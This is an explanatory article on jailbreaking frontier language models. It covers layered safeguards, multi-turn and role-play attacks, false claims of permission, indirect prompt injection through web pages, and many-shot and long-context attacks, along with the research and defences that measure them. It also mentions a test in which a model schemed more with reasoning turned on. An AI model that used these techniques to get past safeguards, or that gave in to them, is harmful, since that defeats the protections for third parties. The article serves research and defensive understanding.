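# Jailbreaking frontier language models with very long prompts and malicious files: why it works and how well models resist

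## What is a jailbreak, and what does it have to get past?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to do something its developer built safeguards to prevent. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time, train them to decline dangerous requests and place further checks around them, and a jailbreak has to get past both. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, covers safeguards against three main dangers in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025): help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

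Developers cannot simply ban these subjects, because much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning it can serve both protection and harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of searching code for vulnerabilities, which the code's owner might do to fix them and an intruder might do to break in. Safeguards therefore have to distinguish harmful from legitimate requests even though the two may look very similar.

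### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units about the length of a short word or part of one. Its context window is all the text it can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers, compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model learned from in training. All four models in the current Claude range accept a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, while the older Claude Opus 4.1 accepts 200,000. A million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. A single request to a model with a window that size can include up to 600 images or PDF pages.

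The user types only a small part of what fills the context window. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. The session opens with about 4,200 tokens of instructions that the user never sees. Later the model opens a file, which adds 1,600 tokens, and runs a search, which adds 600. The user learns that the search ran but does not see its full output. With every new turn, the application sends the whole window to the model again.

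All this material reaches the model as a single sequence. OpenAI documents this format in detail for gpt-oss, a family of models that people outside the company can run on their own machines. Software labels each message with a role: system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. For example, a developer might tell the model to be friendly and give it a tool for looking up the weather, and a user might then ask about the weather in San Francisco. The software writes out the system message, the developer's instructions and the user's question one after another. The model continues the text with a call to the weather tool. The software runs the tool, adds the result as another message and returns the longer sequence to the model, which continues from there. The boundaries between messages are also tokens. The marker that opens a message is number 200006 in the model's vocabulary,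 the same numbered list that contains ordinary words. An uploaded document also becomes a run of tokens inside one of the messages.

When instructions from different roles conflict, a gpt-oss model should put the system message first, then the developer, the user, the assistant and, last, the output of tools. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, has a similar ranking at its core, called the "Chain of Command". But the ranking works only as far as the model has learned to apply it, because a sentence from the developer and a sentence from a stranger's web page reach the model in the same form, distinguished only by a label and their position in the sequence.

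### The layers around the model

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files for extortion. Anthropic lists it among the uses that its safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, should always block. The company describes four kinds of safeguard: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. Because the classifiers examine both the request and the reply, a request for working ransomware can fail at five points.

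Access controls determine who may use which model, based on an account or an organisation's identity, before the user sends any text. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, of the two, only Fable 5 comes with classifiers that can decline a request. A member of the public who wants ransomware therefore gets the version with classifiers. Access controls don't examine the request itself, so they don't protect against an approved customer who asks for something dangerous.

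The next check is on the input, and a safety classifier performs it. This is a separate automated system, usually much smaller than the model it guards, that examines requests or replies and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a request is blocked, the user receives a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some harmless requests so that they miss fewer harmful ones. The input check should stop a blunt request for ransomware. Its task is difficult because it has to predict what a reply would contain from the request alone.

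If the request gets through, it reaches the model itself, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. The model works from the entire window: the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation, every file and every tool result. It produces a refusal the same way it produces any other reply, one token at a time, rather than through a separate component that detects danger, so anything in the window can affect whether it refuses. *AI jailbreak*, Kumari's explainer for the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, identifies two weaknesses. Safety training may not cover every way of framing a request, and it conflicts with the training that rewards the model for following instructions.

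A check on the output can catch harmful replies when the model fails to refuse a request. It has an advantage over the input check because a disguised request may still produce a reply that is plainly ransomware. Such a check can also use the model's internal signals. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor these signals while the model writes and can interrupt a reply or block tool use.

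Monitoring comes last, after the conversation has ended. That is too late to withhold an answer, but monitoring can cover many conversations together, so it may reveal a user who asks for something dangerous in small pieces that are each harmless alone. The provider can then act against the user's account. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 introduction to the first Model Spec that some misuse will get past the model and that its usage policies, which allow such action, should deal with it.

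Anthropic calls this combination "defense in depth" and concedes that no layer is perfect. It also considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. If an attack had a one in ten chance of getting past each of the input check, the refusal training and the output check, and the three failed independently, it would get past all of them one time in a thousand. Independence is a strong assumption, because a single property of a prompt, such as its length, might weaken several layers at once. The attack would then succeed much more often than one time in a thousand.

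### What counts as a success

With so many layers, it matters which ones an attack has defeated. Microsoft's threat researchers, whom Kumari cites, define a jailbreak as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail. If a prompt gets the model to start writing ransomware and the output check then cuts the reply off, the attack has defeated the model's own safeguards but not the system's. When Anthropic tested the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which check both inputs and outputs, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place. A model's measured resistance can therefore depend heavily on whether the tester attacked it with or without its filters.

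Jailbreaks also differ in how many kinds of harmful request they work on. A narrow one might produce a single forbidden reply and fail on the next question. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that, in the words of AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, works "across a wide variety of harmful queries", so a screenshot of one harmful reply cannot show whether a jailbreak is universal. Breadth matters because a serious attack usually takes many steps, and an attacker whose method fails at the fourth step may end up with little of use. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have both proposed severity scales that take breadth into account.

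The usual measure is the attack success rate. It can mean the share of attempts that work, or the share of targets (harmful questions, say) on which an attack works within a stated number of attempts. The second can be much higher than the first. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 2% of the time therefore has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. Testers call this an adaptive attack, while a static attack is one the attacker fixes in advance.

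A jailbreak's measured success rate depends heavily on the test conditions. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study from the network company Cisco, tested 15 closed commercial models and compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several turns of conversation. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports some of the results. The success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73% when attackers could continue after the first reply. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single messages but had the lowest multi-turn rate of all the models, about 8%. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate from 88% to roughly half that. Conley and Chang conclude that a single-turn rate may not be enough to base a safety decision on, and in these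 results it would rank the models in the wrong order for anyone worried about a persistent attacker. To interpret a success rate, readers need to know the number of attempts and turns, the settings, the filters in place and what the testers counted as a success.

### Two meanings of "malicious file"

Reports that a malicious file has broken a model can describe two quite different events.

In one kind of attack, the user is the attacker. They upload a large collection of ordinary documents with a harmful request somewhere among them, hoping the model will answer what it would refuse if asked directly. The people who could be harmed are outside the conversation.

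In the other case, the user is honest and the attacker is a third party, who plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for the user. This is called indirect prompt injection. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes attackers hiding instructions in something an AI agent will come across during a task, such as a web page or forum post, in the hope of hijacking the agent. An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by browsing or sending messages. The user is often the victim, and the damage may be a leaked document or an action that nobody authorised.

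The layers do not protect equally against an attacking user and a third party who plants instructions, so a model could resist one well and the other badly. An attacking user has an account that the developer can close, and asks for content that classifiers and refusal training are meant to block. A third party may have no account at all. The honest user's own request, perhaps to summarise the week's email, is harmless and should pass the input check. The planted instruction may also look harmless. Forwarding a document, for example, is an everyday task that becomes an attack only because the wrong person asked for it. A filter that looks for weapons recipes or ransomware would miss it. The ranking of roles, which gives text from a tool the least authority, should stop the attack, together with limits on what the agent can do. Kumari reports Microsoft's advice to restrict agents' actions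 and to require human approval for sensitive ones. The ranking helps less against an attacking user, who is entitled to give instructions but asks for something forbidden.

### Why would more text help?

The attacks that work have changed as defences have improved. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for leading developers, opened a public jailbreaking contest in September 2024. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that clever contestants could usually break even the best-guarded models within about a day, and that the most successful was a Melbourne lawyer. He said developers have since made their models much harder to break, and attacks on agents now take much more technical skill to set up. Fredrikson sells this kind of testing, and he was giving his impression rather than measured results. Other red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) similarly report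 that simple persuasion now often fails against the best-defended models, while very long, complex prompts and hostile material among ordinary files still sometimes succeed.

It is not obvious why length and mixed material would weaken a model's safeguards when a persuasive argument does not. Five hundred pages of surrounding text do not make a request for ransomware any less dangerous, and every layer of safeguards can still examine it. Anthropic warns programmers that a model's accuracy and recall decline as its context window fills, an effect it calls "context rot". But a model that lost track of its material would be of little use to an attacker, who needs it to find the harmful request, understand it and answer it competently. For the attack to work, the added text has to weaken the safeguards more than it weakens the model's ability to help.

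## Has simple persuasion really stopped working?

The claim that persuasion now mostly fails comes largely from the two founders of Gray Swan, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, both professors at Carnegie Mellon University. Fredrikson told Kahn in October 2026 that when the company's contest began two years earlier, contestants often broke open-source models from Chinese laboratories within minutes but needed many hours against models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The current attacks he described are indirect prompt injections aimed at agents, which do not involve persuading a chatbot. In September 2026, in an interview for CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, he discussed models that refuse a harmful request in conversation but carry it out once they have tools. He also discussed how jailbreaks found on small open-weight models, which anyone can download and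 run, can work on frontier systems.

According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on a December 2026 TechCrunch report, the founder Kolter warned that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.

Neither founder claims that persuasion never works. In *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, an Indian Express article from about May 2026, Fredrikson said that determined people can get past guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort".

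Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells Shade, an automated attacker that tests customers' systems for weaknesses, and Cygnal, a filter that monitors a model's inputs and outputs. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, and Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan benefits if people believe that the big laboratories have made real progress, because they are its customers, and that attacks are becoming more sophisticated, because it sells protection against them. The founders' account encourages both beliefs. On the other hand, few people have seen as many attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its test results, lists 8.5 million conversations with 147 models in its contests since September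 2024.

### Why excuses used to work

Many early jailbreaks were a few sentences of ordinary English. The user asked the model to play a character who had no rules, or made up a respectable reason for wanting the information, and the model answered. In the 2023 paper *Jailbroken*, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt traced such successes to two failures of safety training.

They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but role-play makes them conflict, because refusing would break the character the model was told to play. No fixed rule decides which aim takes priority, so an attacker can adjust the story until the model complies. An invented excuse exploits the same conflict. It would be a good reason to answer if it were true, but the model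 cannot check whether a question about poison comes from a toxicologist or a poisoner.

The other failure is mismatched generalisation, where safety training covers fewer situations than the model's abilities do. A model learns to read from a huge amount of text, then learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore understand a request in a form those examples never included, such as an unusual encoding, but fail to refuse it. Poetry seems to work this way. The Indian Express reports that researchers in Italy got 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls by putting requests into verse. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, said that almost any change of style could have the same effect.

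Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt built attacks on these two ideas and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time. At least one of the attacks worked for every request in a set of harmful prompts from the developers' own red-teaming. They also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, because a larger model trained towards the same aims still has the conflict between them and can understand more kinds of disguised requests.

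### What developers changed

Developers have since trained their models on the attacks that people found. When training examples pair a ruse with a refusal, the model learns, for example, that a request to play a lawless character is still a request for whatever the character would say. This training works best against static attacks, particularly those that people copy from the internet. It helps less against disguises that nobody has thought of yet, so it reduces mismatched generalisation but doesn't eliminate it.

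Many newer models also write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and developers can train them to use those steps to check a request against the rules. Without these steps, a model has to choose between helping and refusing in the first few tokens of its reply. With them, it can first work out that answering a novelist's chemistry question would produce the same instructions as answering a direct one.

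Safety classifiers are less exposed to competing objectives because they aren't trained to stay in character or please the user, so a moving story should have little effect on their output. They can still miss a harmful request that is disguised in an unfamiliar way, because they too learned from examples. Anthropic's test of its first Constitutional Classifiers, described above, suggests how much a filter can add to a model's own refusals.

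### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has tried to measure the combined effect of these changes. A team there looks for universal jailbreaks and uses the time it takes to find one as a rough measure of a model's resistance. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given on 1 December 2025, team member Xander Davies compared two models released six months apart (Davies, 2025). The older one took about 10 minutes to break and the newer one more than seven hours, roughly a fortyfold increase. The team had still broken every model it had tried.

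Part of that increase may come from how the time was measured. For the older model, the team used a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes include little or no searching. The seven hours presumably include finding a new attack. A developer could produce much of the increase just by blocking the known attack. But this would still matter for the claim about persuasion, because simple persuasion mostly reuses familiar tricks, and an attacker without the Institute's skills might give up once those tricks failed.

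Davies attributes the improvement to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, and not to models becoming more intelligent. Using results from a contest that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, he plotted each model's resistance against its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found only a slight upward trend. The summary published with the talk gives an R² of 0.097, so the test score accounts for just under 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies acknowledges that GPQA is a flawed measure of capability, but the result is what one would expect if Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's argument is right. It also means that a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to persuade.

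The time also depended on the subject. The team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to get other harmful content from it. Davies explained that developers had focused on a narrow set of dangers. A company's safety report and a stranger's screenshot can therefore seem to contradict each other when both are accurate, because the report may describe the biological safeguards and the screenshot may show the model being abusive. Times also varied between developers, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

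More recent tests measure resistance in dollars or attempts instead of hours. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI found that two of four frontier models withstood its attacks, while the other two could each be jailbroken for under $300 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Gray Swan's tracker, which covers 54 models, estimates the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons will succeed. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November 2026, the estimates are 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

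These rates are low for one attempt, but repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.9% chance each time would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts, and one with a 6.2% chance would need only 11. iAfrica likewise reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. One success is still much less than the universal jailbreak that Davies's team looks for, so the two sets of figures do not conflict. The tracker's headline rates also combine different kinds of attack, so they do not measure how often persuasion in particular succeeds.

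### What happens when the attacker keeps talking

Cisco's May 2026 study is more useful on that question because Conley and Chang sorted their attacks by strategy. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of the 15 models, 30,090 in all, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. In these, the attacker could respond to a refusal by rewording the request, adopting a persona or splitting the task into parts.

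Success rates across models ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The models that were safest against single prompts lost some of their advantage in multi-turn attacks. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, so multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 even though the two models had similar single-prompt rates.

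The difference should not be attributed to persistence alone. Amazon's three Nova models had lower success rates in the multi-turn test than in the single-prompt test, by almost 35 percentage points for Nova Lite. Extra turns cannot hurt an attacker making the same requests, since the attacker could always stop after the first message, so the two tests must differ in other ways, such as the requests they contain or how they count success. Those differences could also have exaggerated the rise for other models. The multi-turn figures come from only about 97 conversations per model, averaging nearly five attacks each. Attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent, so small differences between models may mean little.

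The results for each strategy test the claim more directly. Help Net Security lists five families: role-play, ambiguous context, reframing after a refusal, breaking a task into pieces, and gradual escalation. Conley and Chang found that average difficulty varied little between strategies, whereas role-play should have done clearly worse if it were obsolete and the subtler methods were not. Within each strategy, attack success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points. Role-play therefore succeeded in more than 79% of attacks on at least one model and in no more than about 20% on at least one other. For an attacker using role-play, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy.

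Simple methods also did well among the single prompts. Impersonation and soft paraphrase, which rely more on deception than on technical skill, were among the three techniques that succeeded most often. Models most often produced hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, which are not the dangers developers have worked hardest to prevent. This pattern fits Davies's finding that one model can resist persuasion on biology but give in easily on other subjects.

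Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would normally have. Their results therefore describe the models' own refusals, and a filtered product may do considerably better. Chang told Help Net Security that such guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also since replaced the models in the study, so its percentages may not hold for the newer ones.

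### Does reasoning make a model harder to persuade?

Conley and Chang changed only the reasoning mode between their tests of Grok 4.1 Fast, so the drop in its multi-turn rate, mentioned earlier, isolates the effect of reasoning better than most comparisons do.

Cisco's report found that Grok was less vulnerable with reasoning mode enabled. The attack success rate was about 43%, which was 44.83 percentage points lower than with reasoning off. Help Net Security also reported a decrease, but Infosecurity Magazine mistakenly reported that reasoning mode made Grok much more vulnerable.

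The result concerns a single model, and other evidence is mixed. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and VentureBeat summarised the findings as showing that reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks. But eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that o4-mini, a reasoning model, was among the three OpenAI models most likely to comply with malicious prompts, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models. OpenAI described the strength of reasoning models as a consistent theme of the exercise, but it also found that Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it on tests of scheming (pursuing hidden aims). Scheming is a different problem from giving in to a user, so this finding is weak evidence about persuasion, but it shows that reasoning does not improve every kind of safety.

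The results are probably mixed because reasoning gives a model a chance to apply its rules but doesn't guarantee that it will. A model with weak safety training may use the extra steps to work out how to fulfill a harmful request. Even with reasoning on, multi-turn attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast almost four times as often as against Claude Opus 4.5.

### Where a plain request still works

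Two reports from 2026 seem to contradict the claim that simple persuasion has stopped working. In the spring, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as ordinary users and tried to plan terrorist attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They got past the safeguards of all four in under 12 hours, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. Two of the chatbots helped plan a vehicle bombing, and the other two helped plan an attack on the electricity grid. A bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosive would have worked.

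That is a serious failure, but it does not show that persuasion alone still defeats the strongest safeguards. Twelve hours is longer than Davies's team needed for the harder of its two models, and it gives a patient user time to try many approaches. Conventional explosives and attacks on the grid with a drone or firearms are also outside the three dangers that the Frontier Model Forum's report covers, so the best-defended companies may have put less of their effort into preventing them. The investigators did show that an attacker can get dangerous help from a leading chatbot without appearing to be an expert.

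The other report concerns real attackers. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of prompts recovered from attackers' own machines. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* reports that most of the time the attackers simply said they had permission and the model complied, and that Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Convective sells guardrails to businesses, so it too has a commercial interest, but the findings are Talos's.

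These logs are weaker evidence about the best-defended models than they seem. An attacker who succeeds with a simple lie has no reason to try anything harder, and one who fails can switch to another model, so simple lies would dominate the logs even if they worked on only some models. Still, the lies did work, and they are especially hard to stop in cybersecurity. Whether a security test is legitimate depends on the owner's consent, so a claim of permission is relevant, but the model usually cannot verify it. Training on known lies helps little because an honest security tester would make the same claim. Some requests don't need a lie. According to Willison (2026), the one that got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards amounted to "fix this code".

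The claim that simple persuasion has stopped working therefore holds best for requests about biological and chemical weapons made to recent closed models whose developers have invested heavily in safeguards. A familiar role-play or an invented excuse in a single message will usually fail there, although repeated attempts may still succeed. The claim is much less reliable for other harmful subjects, even with the same model, and for models whose developers have invested less. It is weakest for dual-use work such as cybersecurity, where a false excuse can be identical to a true one. Better refusal training cannot help a model tell identical excuses apart, so protection in those cases depends more on access controls that check a user's identity and authority outside the conversation.

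## Why does a very long prompt weaken a model's refusals?

Refusal training has to work at every prompt length a model accepts. Long prompts can weaken refusals in two ways. A prompt that contains many examples of an assistant answering harmful questions can lead the model to continue the pattern. Some models also refuse less often, or less predictably, when the extra text is harmless and gives them no pattern to follow. Researchers understand the effect of examples much better, partly because it follows a simple formula.

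### Learning from examples

If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, a language model will usually supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Programmers rely on this to show a model what they want instead of retraining it.

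Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability to overcome refusal training. The attacker fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the question they want answered. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) studied the attack soon after context windows had grown from about 4,000 tokens to the length of several novels. It mainly tested Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. On requests for violent, deceitful and other harmful content, the attack never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. The share of harmful replies was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

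The team also asked yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, and checked whether a model would insult someone who had asked it something harmless. About 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all give the harmful answers to the personality questions. Some members of the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with separate code and a public set of harmful requests called HarmBench, and got consistent results.

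Developers replaced all five models long ago, and the plain attack is now mostly of historical interest. The study still matters because it measured how refusal training fails as a prompt grows.

### A formula for the effect

Counting harmful replies is a crude way to measure a model's resistance, because a model that never complies in a hundred attempts might be close to complying or very far from it. Anil and colleagues used the model's own probabilities instead. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to produce a particular harmful reply even if it would almost never do so. Across their tests, these probabilities followed a power law:

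−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

P is the probability of the harmful reply after *n* examples, and E is an average over many questions. The left-hand side falls as the harmful reply becomes more likely. C measures the model's resistance before the examples have had much effect, α measures how quickly they reduce it, and K is the resistance that would remain however many examples the attacker added. When K is zero, the equation gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and α is the line's steepness.

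P refers to one exact reply, but a model could give the same harmful information in many other words, so P is not the same as an attack success rate.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the formula. Suppose the harmful reply is a single word, so P is the chance that the model gives it. Suppose also that K is 0, α is 0.5, and safety training doubles C from 8 to 16. With natural logarithms, P is then e^(−C/√n).

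| Examples in the prompt | Chance of the harmful reply before training (C = 8) | Chance after training (C = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% |
| 1,024 | 77.9% | 60.7% |

For a prompt with one example, the training reduces the chance of a harmful reply from about one in 3,000 to about one in nine million. But an attacker can cancel this reduction by using four times as many examples, so 64 examples after training have the same effect as 16 before it. In general, if training multiplies C by a factor *k*, the attacker needs *k*^(1/α) times as many examples to get the same effect.

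A developer could remove it only by bringing α close to zero, so that extra examples made no difference, or by raising K. If K were 3, no number of examples could push the chance above about 5%.

The size of the context window limits how many examples an attacker can include. If each example took 300 tokens (also an invented figure), a window of 200,000 tokens would hold about 670 examples and a window of a million about 3,300. With α at 0.5, making the window five times larger cancels a 2.2-fold increase in C. A developer could therefore lose much of the benefit of better safety training by letting the model read longer documents.

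### Why more training did not stop it

Anil and colleagues tracked C and α while models went through ordinary safety training. Supervised learning, in which a model imitates good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for them, both raised C and left α nearly unchanged.

To make a model resist the attack, the researchers then trained it on good replies to prompts with up to ten harmful examples and tested it on prompts with up to 30. The model became much less likely to give a harmful reply to a short prompt, but each added example still weakened its resistance at about the same rate as before. Reinforcement learning on a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family had the same result. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reported that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

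One way to understand the result is to treat the examples as evidence. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) models in-context learning as an ideal learner applying Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. In an invented case, safety training might set the odds at a million to one against the assistant in the text answering harmful questions. If each example doubled the odds in favour, they would be about even after 20 examples. If more training raised the starting odds to a trillion to one, the attacker would need about 40 examples to reach even odds.

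This toy version is too simple to match the measurements, because in it training adds a fixed amount to the number of examples an attack needs, whereas under the power law training multiplies that number. In both, training that only changes the model's starting point cannot stop an attack that can use unlimited examples. Anil and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result, that if a model does Bayesian inference over its context, some long enough prompt will draw out any behaviour the model is capable of.

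The evidence that in-context learning is the cause is good but indirect. On six sets of questions unrelated to harm, performance followed the same kind of power law as the number of examples grew. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family, which tend to learn better from examples, also had a higher α, which made them more vulnerable. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the power law again in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Harmful and harmless learning could still follow the same formula through different mechanisms inside the model, and Anil and colleagues left testing this to later work. If the mechanism is the same, weakening it to stop the attack might also make the model worse at learning from examples, which is one of its most useful abilities.

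Raising C is still worthwhile because context windows are finite, and a large enough increase could make the attack prompt too long for a particular product. The protection is fragile, though, because combining the examples with an unrelated jailbreak made the attack work with shorter prompts.

A shorter context window would stop the attack entirely, but users would lose the benefit of long inputs. Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. In one test, a prompt with 205 examples got deceptive content from the model 61% of the time. When the researchers put examples of refusals in front of it, the rate fell only to 54%. When they put a few sentences of warning before and after it, the rate fell to 2%. However, the test used a static attack, and the team had not yet measured whether the warnings would make the model less useful in ordinary use.

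### A drift inside the model

Anil and colleagues measured what the models were likely to write. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model as the examples accumulate. A model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. Activations for harmful requests tend to differ from those for harmless ones, so a researcher can draw a map with a region for each.

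The team placed 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 harmful examples before a harmful request in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and recorded where the request fell on the map. With one example, it fell in the harmful region and the models refused. With 2, 4 and 8, it moved steadily closer to the harmless requests, and with 16 it fell among them. The models seem to have gradually stopped recognising the danger, as the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal faded a little with each added example.

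Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as a temporary version of fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to change a model's behaviour. They argue that, to a first approximation, reading *N* harmful examples shifts the activations Z for a request by

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z·∇L

where L measures how badly the model predicts each harmful answer, the gradients ∇ show how Z and L change as the weights change, and η is the size of the step. This is the direction in which the activations would move if someone had actually trained the model on those examples. The shift vanishes when the request ends, because the weights never change.

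The formula does not explain everything the team observed. It averages over the examples, so adding more of the same kind would not increase the shift unless η also grew. The approximation also holds only for small steps. The theory therefore fits the measured gradual drift only loosely, and the paper overstates its case when it calls the derivation a proof.

This idea leads to a simple defence, in which the system adds one fixed example of a harmful request followed by a refusal after the user's text. Against attacks with 32 harmful examples, this cut their success rate on HarmBench from 63.5% to 4.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 10.2% to 4.5% for GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It hardly affected ordinary use. On Llama, refusals of harmless requests in one test rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, and the score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%.

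The defence depended heavily on where the example was placed. The same example reduced the attack's success rate on Llama only to 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt and to 42.5% in the middle. These models process text from left to right, so text after a request cannot change how the model has already represented that request. The defence must act on what the model computes next, just before it begins to reply. A simpler explanation than the paper's is that the last text the model processes before replying is a refusal.

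The exact figures are uncertain. The paper gives the attack success rate against undefended Qwen with 32 examples as 39.5% in one place and 22.0% in another, where it reaches 39.5% only with 256 examples. The team also used existing attacks and did not report one designed around the added example.

Without the defence, many-shot prompts succeeded against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro only about 10% of the time. With 256 examples, they succeeded 10.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3. Anil and colleagues had warned that larger models might be even more vulnerable unless developers fixed the problem, so developers have probably made progress against this particular attack. That progress does not extend to every attack that uses context. On the same requests, a conversation that escalated over several turns succeeded against GPT-4o 46% of the time.

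### Filler that teaches nothing

Adding examples also makes a prompt longer, so some of the effect may come from length alone. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the topic, style, format and density of the examples in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and concluded that length mattered most. Repeated examples and random text could both get past a model's safeguards, even though random text contains no pattern of compliance to copy.

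However, length alone cannot explain many-shot jailbreaking. In one of Anil and colleagues' tests, one set of examples worked and another failed because of what the examples were about. Long many-shot prompts most likely combine the effects of length and of the examples themselves, in proportions that vary between models.

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported that lengthening a prompt with ordinary, harmless text was enough to lower refusals in several small or older models, although attacks on one of them did not succeed more often.

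*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from 2024 or earlier with more realistic material. Workers collected documents on sensitive subjects from the internet and wrote instructions about them that might lead a model to reply unsafely. The benchmark has 1,543 cases, with documents that average 5,424 words. Each model received each instruction both alone and with its document. Adding the document lowered GPT-4o's rate of safe replies from 73.7% to 40.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 94.0% to 76.8% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 74.2% to 13.4%. Only the two Claude 3.5 models stayed above 55%.

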